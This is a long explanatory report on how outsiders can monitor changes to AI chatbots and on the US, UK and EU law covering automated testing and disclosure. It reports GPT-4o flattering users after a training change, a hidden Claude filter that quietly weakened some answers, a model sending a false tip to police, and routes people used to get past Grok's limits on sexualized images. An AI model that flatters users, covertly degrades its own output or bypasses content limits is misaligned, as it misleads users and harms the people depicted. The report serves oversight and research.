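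Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples ultimately allowed it to find and fix the problems. It also promised to test every system prompt change more broadly, make releases more gradual, and have more of its staff use the same version that customers get.

### Changes that users noticed within days

System prompt changes can be much more conspicuous. On 14 May 2025, Grok's question-answering account on the social network X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) cites a reply to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. xAI later said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the account's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

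In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI acknowledged that the change had bypassed its review process for prompts. It promised further checks on employees' edits. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized modification for an incident in February. The company did not name the person responsible, and outsiders could not verify its explanation from Grok's answers, because they would have looked the same if management had approved the edit.

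Users were bound to notice this change quickly because Grok posts its replies in public. The problem lasted a few hours, so a weekly monitor would probably have missed it. If it was visible for six hours, a daily check at a random time would have had a one-in-four chance of catching it. An hourly check through the API would have missed it if the edit affected only the prompt used on X, as xAI's description suggests.

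After the incident, xAI posted Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, which gave outsiders another page to monitor. A scheduled comparison of successive versions would reveal every published edit. But someone bypassing the normal process could change the running prompt without changing the published file, so monitors should test the product as well as read the file.

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users took slightly longer to identify. The company finished releasing it on Friday 25 April 2025 and spent the weekend studying early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports of ChatGPT praising almost any idea, including delusional and destructive ones.

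Several expert testers had told OpenAI before the release that the model "felt" slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company suspects that one of its training changes, which rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, helped cause the excessive agreeableness that other users then exposed.

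This matters for any monitor that relies on satisfaction ratings. A better probe would describe the same foolish business plan to ChatGPT every day and record whether ChatGPT recommended it. It could have caught the change on 25 April, but only if someone had thought to test for flattery beforehand. A monitor that measured only mathematics and programming might have missed the change, as OpenAI's own evaluations did. Dima and colleagues used more general tests of tone and vocabulary, which might have detected a change that no one had predicted.

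A daily record would also have shown more than one change. Late on Sunday, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, a test account could have received the old model, the flattering model, the flattering model with the edited prompt, and then the old model again. Two accounts tested on that Monday could have been on different versions.

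OpenAI first explained the withdrawal in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and published the longer account three days later, on 2 May. It promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a release, and announce even subtle updates. Users exposed the problem at least as fast as a daily monitor would have. The monitor would mainly have added a dated record of all four stages.

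### A restriction designed to be invisible

The filter in Claude Fable 5 that weakened some answers about building AI systems was a deliberate policy. The usual observations would probably not have revealed it, because a request that triggered it produced no refusal, error or switch to another model. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the possible methods, which included rewriting the prompt, using steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal signals while it runs), and adding a small set of specially trained weights.

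Anthropic estimated that the filter would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. A monitor sending 1,000 typical requests a day would have triggered it about once every three days and received an answer that looked normal. The monitor would also have had no earlier behaviour to compare against, since the filter had been there from the first day.

A monitor that suspected a filter could have compared the new model's performance across subjects instead of across dates. An Anthropic executive told Goldman that the model performed 10 to 20 points better than earlier models such as Opus 4.8. If that lead held for ordinary programming but disappeared for tasks such as building the infrastructure to train large models, a hidden restriction would be a plausible explanation. But the model might just have improved less in that area, so the comparison could justify asking the company about a restriction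 without proving that one existed.

People found the restriction within hours of the release on 9 June by reading Anthropic's safety document, and the company apologized the next day. Reading was much faster than testing, but it worked only because Anthropic had disclosed the restriction. Without that one paragraph in the document, users and monitors would have had little chance of finding the restriction soon.

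Anthropic said it hid the filter because an invisible safeguard can be narrower and ready sooner. People can probe a visible one for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Willison (2026) reports this explanation in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, along with the filter's replacement. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice each time, and the API would return a reason for refusing.

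A monitor that only records refusals could easily misread this reversal. Requests that previously received a weakened answer would now count as refusals, so the refusal rate would rise even though the company had become more open. Anthropic also warned that its filters might flag more harmless requests while it refined the filters, so part of any rise could be a real increase in blocking. To separate these two causes, a monitor would need saved answers from before the change and a set of harmless requests on related subjects.

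### An announced limit that testers could get around

In January 2026, outside tests found the opposite problem, an announced restriction that did not cover the whole product. For weeks, people had been using Grok to make sexualized images of women and children without their consent. On 9 January, Grok's account on X began answering requests with "Image generation and editing are currently limited to paying subscribers".

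Some news reports accepted this as true. Fortune (2026) reported that the vast majority of users could no longer use the feature. But CNN (2026) found that the limit applied only when someone tagged Grok in a public post. Any user could still press the "edit image" button on a picture on X, and Grok's own website and app still generated images for free. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) also noted that the app remained free, and 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* called the paywall "pretty leaky".

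Hart reported the most thorough test that day in *No, Grok hasn't paywalled its deepfake image feature*. The Verge used free accounts on Grok's website, in its app and in the Grok tab on X. In all three, Grok complied with requests to create or edit images, including one to undress a person completely. X did not respond to The Verge's request for comment.

On 14 January, X, which had earlier restricted who could make images with Grok, announced a restriction on what those images could show, meant to stop Grok from undressing real people (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). The results were again uneven. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, found that people could get around the new rule through Grok's website or Grok Imagine. On 20 January, however, Grok refused a journalist's request for a sexual image and replied that users could no longer "reliably"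 generate such pictures (Desmarais, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*).

AI Forensics had also examined 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and found that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. This is weaker evidence that the rule had failed than the routes around it, because the rule applied to images of real people and the total doesn't separate those from invented characters. The refusal the journalist received doesn't contradict the evidence of those routes, since it was a response to one request, which may have gone through a different route. Grok's statement about its own restrictions is weak evidence by itself, as the message of 9 January had shown. When Desmarais asked xAI about the findings, the company's automated reply was "legacy media lies".

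Two weeks later, nine reporters tested Grok with a series of prompts for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Grok still produced sexualized images at times, even when the reporters warned that the people shown did not consent. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing them in the same numbers. The public account had therefore changed much more than the chatbot people used in private.

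Together, these reports fill only part of a table.

| Route | 9 January, free accounts | After the 14 January rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging Grok in a post on X | Refused, with a link to subscribe | Far fewer sexualized images by 3 February |
| "Edit image" button on X | Worked | No separate result |
| Grok tab on X | Worked | No separate result |
| Grok's website | Worked | Still open, according to AI Forensics |
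| Grok's app | Worked | No separate result |
| Grok Imagine | No separate result | Still open, according to AI Forensics |

Running the same requests in a test matrix, on every date and for every combination of route, account tier and region, would fill the gaps. These six routes, free and paid accounts, and three countries make 36 combinations. Region matters because laws on such images differ, and a company may block the images only where the law requires it.

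Each combination needs two requests, because X introduced two kinds of limit. Both requests can use a photograph of the tester. The first asks for a jacket in another colour, which shows whether image editing is available. The second asks for the jacket to be replaced with swimwear, which tests the content rule without involving anyone who hasn't agreed. Running the test once a day from 8 January to 3 February would have taken just under 2,000 requests in total.

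If the paywall worked the same way in all three countries, the jacket request would have started failing on 9 January in only 3 of the 36 combinations, where a free account tagged Grok in a post. After 14 January, the swimwear request should have started failing wherever the new rule was working, while the jacket request still succeeded in the other 33 combinations. The matrix would have dated each change to within a day and shown whether a loophole closed later or opened again. It would also have shown whether the route, the account, the country or chance explained the different results that AI Forensics and Desmarais got, though distinguishing chance from the other explanations would have required several repeats.

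This case supports outside monitoring more strongly than the others do. Complaints had exposed the abuse but were a poor test of the remedy, because people who could still make the images had little reason to report it. Journalists tested the remedy within a day, without a schedule. A daily test matrix would hardly have been faster on 9 January, but it would also have covered the weeks between their articles.

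## Legal risks of logging in and testing automatically

A test matrix like the one for Grok needs several accounts, automated browsers and weeks of repeated requests, and the terms of AI products often forbid at least one of these. In the United States, the two most relevant bodies of law are computer crime law, which punishes entering a system without permission, and contract law, which lets a company enforce the terms its users accept. Since 2021, courts have narrowed computer crime law considerably but have done less to limit contract claims, so a monitor can breach a contract without committing a crime.

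### Reading public pages

The main American computer crime statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It forbids obtaining information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. Companies can also sue under it, usually by showing a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Congress never defined "authorization", and companies long argued that breaking a website's rules ended a user's authorization.

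The Supreme Court weakened that argument in Van Buren v. United States (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a license plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court ruled 6–3 that this did not violate the CFAA, because the test is whether a person may enter a system or part of it, whatever the purpose. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) calls this the "gates-up-or-down" analysis. A footnote left open whether only technical barriers such as passwords count as gates, or whether contracts and policies can too.

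The leading case on copying public web pages is hiQ v. LinkedIn. hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might quit, and LinkedIn told it to stop and tried to block its software. In April 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that copying pages anyone can open without a password probably isn't access "without authorization". The court didn't settle the question because it was deciding only on a preliminary injunction.

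hiQ still lost the case. In November 2022 the trial court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping (collecting data automatically) and by using contractors who logged in with fake accounts. The two sides settled the next month, with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn.

A company's terms may not cover someone who has not logged in. In Meta v. Bright Data (January 2024), a federal judge in California read the terms of Facebook and Instagram as governing people's use of their accounts. Bright Data, which sells scraped data, had accounts on both sites, but Meta could not show that Bright Data was logged in when it collected the data, so the judge ruled that it had not broken the terms. Meta dropped the rest of the case, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

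Four months later, another judge on the same court dismissed X's claims against Bright Data for a different reason. ArentFox Schiff's *Can You Prevent AI From Scraping Your Website Data?* explains that X argued Bright Data had accepted a ban on scraping when it opened an account. The judge held that federal copyright law overrode the contract claims because X was in effect claiming control over posts that belonged to its users.

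The law firm Skadden (2024) described the decision as arguably a significant departure from earlier cases and noted that X held only a non-exclusive license to the posts. Other courts may not follow the decision.

The legal risk is low for a monitor that reads release notes, status pages or Grokipedia's public logs without logging in. The remaining danger is overloading a site. A company can sue over harm to its servers under the tort of trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property), but a hundred page views a day won't cause such harm.

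### Logging in with one's own account

Someone who logs in with a valid password is using access the company gave them. After Van Buren, it is hard to call this unauthorized, even if they use a script. The Ninth Circuit had already held in Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016) that breaking a site's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. Since May 2022, Justice Department policy has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges based only on a breach of a website's terms. That policy doesn't bind companies, which can still file civil suits.

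A company can bring a contract claim without showing unauthorized access. People who open an account click to accept the terms, and if they break those terms, the company can sue them, ask a court to order them to stop, or close the account.

The terms differ on automation. OpenAI's Terms of Use of 11 December 2024 forbid users to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output", which fairly describes a script that saves ChatGPT's answers every morning. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms ban access "through automated or non-human means, whether through a bot, script, or otherwise", unless the user has an API key or Anthropic has explicitly permitted it. Google's terms of 22 May 2024 are narrower, forbidding automated access "in violation of the machine-readable instructions on our web pages", meaning files such as robots.txt that list pages programs should not access.

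Anyone who uses Grok inside X has also accepted X's terms. The version a research group accepted in 2019 included the clause "scraping the Services without the prior consent of Twitter is expressly prohibited", as quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. X's November 2024 terms send disputes to courts in Texas, where Ninth Circuit rulings are not binding, so the case law that best protects monitors might not apply to a suit by X.

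Companies revise these terms often, so a monitor should save a dated copy of each version it accepts. These copies could matter in court. In the Bright Data case, according to *Elon Musk’s Gifts to Web Scrapers*, the judge refused to let X rely on an amendment made after it filed the suit.

X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a research group, is the closest case so far to a suit against an outside monitor. CCDH had scraped public posts to study hate speech on the platform. X sued in 2023, claiming that the scraping broke its terms and that the research had cost it millions of dollars in advertising. On 25 March 2024 the judge dismissed the case, treating it as an attempt to punish CCDH for its criticism. The losses X wanted to recover came from advertisers reading CCDH's reports, and the scraping itself had done little or no damage.

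X appealed, and the case is awaiting a decision after a hearing on 30 September 2026, according to the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. The institute and other civil liberties groups had argued that using terms of service to shut down public-interest research violates public policy. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the judges appeared skeptical of X at the hearing and that one questioned its claim for contract damages.

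A win for CCDH on damages would help monitors, because the largest loss a company is likely to claim is the harm from bad publicity. But it wouldn't make bans on automation unenforceable. A company could still close a monitor's account, and CCDH would have spent more than three years in court.

### Software that acts inside an account

Amazon v. Perplexity concerns a program that, like a feature check, operates a website through a user's account. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's computer. When someone asks its assistant to find a product on Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

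Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity from using its agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had obtained, as Jones Day (2026) reports. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold, then threw it out on 4 August. The judges reasoned that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", and that the user is the one who accesses Amazon. According to McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, they also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for using such agents.

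The ruling gives more protection to people who write monitoring software than to people who run it. Wang and colleagues published their tool, and under the court's reasoning, anyone else who runs it is probably responsible for their own access. A person who runs a feature check is the user, and the court did not decide whether such access is authorized. The court added in a footnote that the outcome "does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access" through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy's post, asked whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users themselves.

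How the software connects may matter too. The court relied on the fact that the user's browser, not Perplexity, communicated with Amazon. A monitoring service that logged in to volunteers' accounts from its own servers would have a weaker defence than Perplexity had.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The case is now back before the trial court. If Amazon wins there, AI companies with similar terms will have a recent precedent for contract claims over automation.

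Most monitors are unlikely to be sued, but they are much more likely to lose their accounts. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who had been studying political advertising through volunteers' browsers, and it didn't need a judge's approval. Losing an account also interrupts the monitor's record, since a new account may be on a different version of the product.

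### Opening accounts under invented details

Researchers have good reasons to use test accounts. A personal account's history can affect the results, and a company that recognizes a researcher's name might treat the account differently. Wang and colleagues created new anonymous accounts for their study.

The most helpful American ruling is Sandvig v. Barr (2020). Researchers wanted to test job sites for discrimination by creating fictitious employers and applicants, which the sites' terms prohibited, and they feared prosecution. A federal judge in Washington, D.C. ruled that breaking those terms would not violate the CFAA. The judge wrote that a contrary rule risked "turning each website into its own criminal jurisdiction". But other courts don't have to follow a trial court's decision, and this one concerned only criminal law. The sites could still have sued for breach of contract or deleted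 the accounts.

hiQ's experience is less encouraging. Its contractors' fake profiles were part of the breach of contract, and in the settlement hiQ also accepted liability under the CFAA for using fake accounts to reach pages behind a login. A settlement sets no precedent, but it does suggest that false accounts are harder to defend than ordinary scraping.

OpenAI's terms require accurate information at registration, so signing up under an invented name is a second breach, in addition to the automation. Telling a chatbot invented facts from a properly registered account, as Jarin and colleagues did with the two people they made up for their memory tests, doesn't deceive the company about who its customer is. Using a false payment name or a borrowed identity document is much more serious than either practice, because ordinary fraud law could apply.

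Companies also have a legitimate reason to look for fake accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, to train their own models on its answers. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a feature check sending three messages a day would exceed in about eight months. Companies therefore can't distinguish a monitor's account from those accounts by volume alone.

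### Submitting test content

Most feature checks send harmless text to a chatbot and affect nobody else. Legal problems arise when a check changes something other people use or involves unlawful content.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) also forbids intentionally damaging a computer without authorization, and it defines damage to include impairing the integrity of data. Testing Grokipedia by sending true corrections through its public form almost certainly doesn't qualify. Sending deliberately false ones is riskier, because xAI could argue that the tester meant to corrupt its encyclopedia. That argument might fail, since xAI invites suggestions and decides which to accept, but testers can avoid it by sending only true corrections.

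Anthropic reported that one of its models sent a false tip to a police website, which shows the same danger in an automated test that reaches outside the product. If a monitor's test lets a chatbot browse or fill in forms, the monitor should restrict the chatbot to pages the monitor controls.

Refusal probes can breach a contract even when a person types them. Google's terms, for example, forbid jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) outside the company's own testing programs. Asking a model to repeat a Wikipedia page, as AI Watchman does, is much less likely to cause trouble than asking it for working malware. A monitor can often detect a rule change with a mild request close to the boundary of what the model refuses.

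Good intentions may be no defence when a test involves sexual images. American law has no general research exception for images of child sexual abuse, so an outsider must never test whether a product will make them. In Britain, it has been an offence since February 2026 to create an intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask for one to be created. The request can be an offence even if the chatbot refuses. The swimwear probe described earlier avoids this consent problem, but the company's content rules may still forbid it.

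### Continuing after a block

Legal risk rises most sharply when a company tells someone directly to stop and they continue. Power Ventures ran a website that let people manage several social networks in one place, and it accessed their Facebook accounts with their permission. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP address, but Power switched addresses and continued. The Ninth Circuit held that Power's access was unauthorized from the time it received the letter, even though the account holders had consented.

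Judge Chesney relied on Power Ventures when she ruled against Perplexity, which had allegedly behaved in a similar way. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and claims, according to PPC Land, that Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it within 24 hours. The appeals court distinguished Power Ventures without overruling it. Perplexity successfully argued that someone else was doing the accessing, but a monitor that logs in for itself can't make that argument, so Power Ventures remains the case it has most reason to worry about.

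The rule appears to be more lenient for public pages, since hiQ also received a letter and faced technical blocks. The difference is that a company can withdraw permission to use a password-protected account more easily than permission to read a page that is open to everyone.

A notice that the account has used up its daily messages is not a block in this sense, because the user can continue after waiting, as Wang and colleagues did. Moving the remaining probes to a second account to avoid the wait is different, because OpenAI's terms forbid users to "circumvent any rate limits or restrictions". A message aimed at the software itself is more clearly a block. When Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, in September 2026, customers saw a popup warning that access by "an unauthorized AI agent" violated Amazon's conditions of use.

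The $5,000 loss threshold gives a small monitor some protection against a civil CFAA claim. In January 2025, a federal judge in Delaware set aside a jury's verdict for the airline Ryanair against Booking.com because Ryanair had not proved a large enough loss. But even a few messages could lead to a loss above the threshold, because the time a company's employees spend investigating can count. In the Power Ventures case, that time brought Facebook's loss above $5,000.

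Getting around a block can also violate the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. In Ticketmaster v. RMG (2007), a court in California found that software that got past CAPTCHAs probably violated this rule, because the ticket pages behind them were copyrighted. Solving a CAPTCHA by hand, as in the study by Jarin and colleagues, does not bypass it, but using software to solve it or to hide an automated browser from bot detection is harder to defend.

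Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from this rule. In the 2024 round, a petition proposed letting researchers bypass protections on generative AI systems to study bias and other harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer crime section supported research of this kind, but the Register of Copyrights recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian agreed that October. The Register's main reason was that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies closing accounts and enforcing their terms, which an exemption would not prevent. That assessment is probably correct for an ordinary feature check. The next round is due to finish in late 2027.

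### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer with intent to gain access that one knows is unauthorized, even if the access causes no damage and produces no data. In DPP v. Bignell (1997), a court acquitted two police officers who had used a police database for private purposes, much as the US Supreme Court later did in Van Buren. The House of Lords criticized part of the Bignell reasoning in 1999. How far a website's terms can determine what counts as authorized remains unclear, but a monitor who has read a ban on bots can't easily plead ignorance of it.

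The Act was written without a defence for research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering one for people who find and report security weaknesses. A defence limited to security might not cover someone who checks whether a chatbot can still edit pictures.

European Union law is more explicit about terms of service. A 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalize intentional access without right when it is committed "by infringing a security measure", at least in cases that are not minor. Its preamble adds that a breach of a user policy or terms of service should not be the sole basis for criminal proceedings. National laws can go further, so a monitor still has to check the law of the country where it works.

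In Ryanair v. PR Aviation (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that a website's owner can use its terms to restrict scraping of a database even if neither copyright nor database law protects it. European researchers have some legal rights to request data from platforms, but these rights don't automatically override a chatbot's terms.

Data protection law applies to the answers and screenshots a monitor stores. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain has retained in its own version, an answer about a named politician is personal data, and so is a screenshot that shows the account holder's name or the titles of old conversations. An organization that stores such records needs a legal basis, which for research will often be a public task or a legitimate interest. It should keep no more than it needs. Records of political questions need particular care because the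 GDPR gives extra protection to information about people's political opinions.

This conflicts somewhat with the advice to save complete pages. A reasonable compromise is to run the probe in an account with no other conversations, restrict access to the full pages, and remove names and account details from anything the monitor publishes. The red-circle check is likely to collect only the account holder's personal data, but a project that records chatbots' answers about private individuals needs a proper review before it begins.

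### Proposals for a safe harbor

A safe harbor is a promise not to punish people who follow stated rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asked AI companies not to sue over good-faith research that follows established rules for reporting flaws, and not to suspend the accounts of researchers whom an independent body, such as a university, had reviewed. Hundreds of researchers signed a letter supporting the proposal.

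A monitor would gain more from the second commitment, because lawsuits over feature checks are unlikely, while a single automated suspension can end a two-year record. Companies would also find it harder to accept, because they would have to leave alone some accounts that their security software has flagged. They worry about load as well as fraud and the copying of models. Three messages a day add almost no load, but a general exception for research would also attract people running millions of prompts and people who falsely claim to be researchers. Independent review is meant to meet that objection, but it causes delay and excludes journalists and hobbyists who have no institution behind them.

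In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with people who find security flaws, published a safe harbor for AI research. Organizations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorized, take no legal action over it, and grant limited exemptions from their terms. The safe harbor covers only those organizations' systems, so a monitor has to check whether the product's owner has adopted it.

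Safe harbor schemes mainly protect people who find and report a flaw. They suit scheduled monitoring poorly, because a monitor may spend a year recording only that a feature works. A safe harbor for monitors would have to cover repeated harmless checks that find nothing. It could limit each researcher to, say, twenty messages a day from an account registered in their real name. That much access would be of little use to anyone trying to copy a model.

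### Applying this to a daily check

Besides limiting their speed, Wang and colleagues involved no real users or sensitive data, and the guidance published with their tool stresses compliance with laws and terms. These precautions reduce the harm a study can do, which would help in any dispute, but they don't remove the breach of contract. The speed limit could even count against the researchers, because they explain that it was partly meant to reduce "bot-detection triggers", which a company's lawyer might describe as avoiding detection.

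Suppose a researcher in California runs the red-circle check every morning from a paid account in their own name, after logging in by hand. The check sends about 1,100 messages a year, fewer than Wang and colleagues' script sent in a single run through its prompts. Prosecution under the CFAA is very unlikely, and a company suing under it would have trouble showing either unauthorized access or sufficient loss. The automated check probably still breaks the terms of ChatGPT or Claude, but the damages would be tiny, so the main practical risk is losing the account.

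A second account improves the evidence, but inventing a person to open it increases the legal risk. Asking a colleague to open one under their own name is safer. The different owners should make little difference to a red circle if memory is off and the accounts have no other use.

Written permission from the company would solve most of the legal problems, but it might spoil the measurement by revealing the test account. Constantin reports that Amazon complained about Muse partly because the agent does not identify itself while browsing. A researcher could ask for permission in general terms, stating the number of messages and the dates without naming the accounts. If the company refused, the researcher would be worse off than before asking, because continuing would then be a knowing breach.

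The researcher should decide in advance how to respond to a block. If the site suspends the account or warns against automation, the script should stop, save the notice and record the interruption as missing data. Opening a replacement account or disguising the browser would turn a minor breach of contract into something closer to the conduct in Power Ventures. It is better to write to the company and consult a lawyer before resuming.

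A team can also avoid the automation clauses altogether by having a person do the check. Uploading one picture and asking two or three questions takes perhaps five minutes, or about 30 hours a year if done daily. Two of the studies that compared websites with APIs used this manual approach. It is impractical for thousands of prompts or hourly checks, but a small team could keep up a daily check of a few important features for years.

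## Whether companies must disclose changes or give researchers access

The terms of service that restrict outside monitoring usually also let the company change its product at any time, but some laws limit that freedom. European consumer law comes close to requiring notice of every change to a chatbot subscription. In the United States, a company usually doesn't have to disclose a change unless staying silent would make something it has said misleading.

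### Subscriptions in the European Union

The main rule is Article 19 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), usually called the Digital Content Directive. It applies when a company supplies a digital service to a consumer over a period of time and changes it more than is necessary to keep it in line with the contract. The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it, the consumer must not pay extra, and the company must inform the consumer clearly.

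The duties are stricter if the change makes the service more than slightly worse. The company must then give notice reasonably in advance, in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The notice must describe the change, its timing and the consumer's right to end the contract free of charge within 30 days. The consumer does not have this right if the company lets them keep the old version at no extra cost.

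The basic duty to inform also covers improvements and neutral changes. A release note that mentions only "subtle changes to the way it responds", as OpenAI's did in April 2025, may not be clear enough. But security patches and bug fixes that keep the service as promised fall outside Article 19, and a company could argue that a move to new chips does too.

The directive protects only consumers, meaning people acting outside their work. A business that buys access to an API has no rights under it, and neither does a university that pays for a test account. It also covers free services if users provide personal data, unless the company uses the data only to run the service or obey the law. It would therefore probably cover a free chatbot if the company trains its models on users' conversations.

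A newer rule, Directive 2024/825, has required EU countries since 27 September 2026 to ban companies from withholding the fact that a software update will negatively affect the use of a digital service. The practice is on a list of those that are unfair in all circumstances, so a consumer authority does not have to show that the omission influenced anyone's decision.

The directive's example is a phone update that drains the battery or slows down apps. Its definition of "software update" includes functionality updates, but no court has decided whether a change on a company's servers counts. A company also breaks the rule only if it had the information it withheld. According to the preamble, developers are expected to know the effects of their updates, but that is harder to assume for language models. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had a reasonable defence for its 100-word limit in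 Claude Code until its wider tests revealed the harm.

The European Commission proposed a further reform, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the act would turn the existing directive on unfair practices into a regulation, which the Commission could enforce itself in cases affecting much of the EU. Fines could reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would not apply until a year after entering into force.

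### What regulators receive and the public does not

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, also requires providers to inform users of "any significant change to the terms and conditions" (Article 14, in the text published by the Council of the EU). This duty applies to changes in the contract, so a company could replace its model without having to notify users under it.

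New refusals may be an exception. The same article requires the terms to describe restrictions on material that users provide, including automated moderation. If a chatbot stopped editing photographs of people, its provider might have to add that rule to the terms and then announce it. A stricter setting on an existing filter probably wouldn't require new terms. It is also unsettled whether a chatbot counts as an intermediary when it answers without searching the web.

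The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires more detailed records but does not make most of them public. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. The provider must also give companies that build the model into their own products a separate set of documents about its capabilities and limits, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider could therefore document a change correctly without telling its users.

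European Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat further training by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. An update therefore calls for revised documents but does not necessarily count as a new model. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Enforcement of the EU's AI Act began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The European Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself, restrict its sale and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Parliament had approved amendments in June, including a ban on "nudifier" apps, but its press release *AI Act* (2026) describes them as keeping the law's main provisions.

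These powers make monitoring records more useful than they would be under the documentation duty alone. An outsider cannot read a model's file, but can give the AI Office the date of a sudden change and suggest checking the file against that date.

### The United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the commission's 1983 policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A company that removes a feature but keeps advertising it fits this description well, though it would be much harder to accuse if it corrected its advertising.

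In International Harvester (1984), the commission considered a company's failure to disclose a danger. The company had known for years that hot fuel could spurt from its tractors' tanks but had not warned owners adequately. The commission found this unfair because people had suffered severe burns, but it declined to call silence alone deceptive. A practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Making a chatbot's answers shorter or less accurate would rarely meet that test, but weakening a safeguard for suicidal users without disclosing it might.

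Only the commission can bring a case under this Act. Many state consumer laws let individuals sue, but a company's terms may require private arbitration and usually reserve the right to change the service.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is closer to a disclosure rule for model updates. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. As enacted, it requires developers to publish a report when they release a new model of this size or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

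SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", so the developer makes the first judgment. A new round of training that gives a model dangerous skills would probably qualify. A new system prompt, filter or routing rule doesn't change the weights, so a company could say it hadn't modified the model. The GPT-4o update that flattered users would be a difficult case even if the model were large enough for the law to apply, because the update affected users considerably but had little to do with the catastrophic risks the law addresses. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation.

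### A paid editing feature disappears

Suppose a company removes the image editor from a chatbot's paid plan without notice. A subscriber in the EU has a strong complaint if editing was a significant part of the plan. The company should have given advance notice, and the subscriber can leave and recover the unused part of a prepaid fee. Someone who paid €240 for a year and left after five months would recover €140.

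The 30 days start when the change is made or when the consumer receives the notice, whichever is later. If the company never sends a notice, the consumer can argue that the period has not begun. A court might not accept an unlimited right to leave, but the wording still gives companies a reason to send the notice.

A daily feature check would show that editing worked on one date and failed on the next for a particular plan and country, but not whether the company removed the feature or broke it by accident. The cause matters less here than in most investigations because European law covers both cases. A deliberate removal falls under Article 19. An unrepaired fault is a failure to supply what the contract promised, and for a continuing service the company must prove that the service met the contract.

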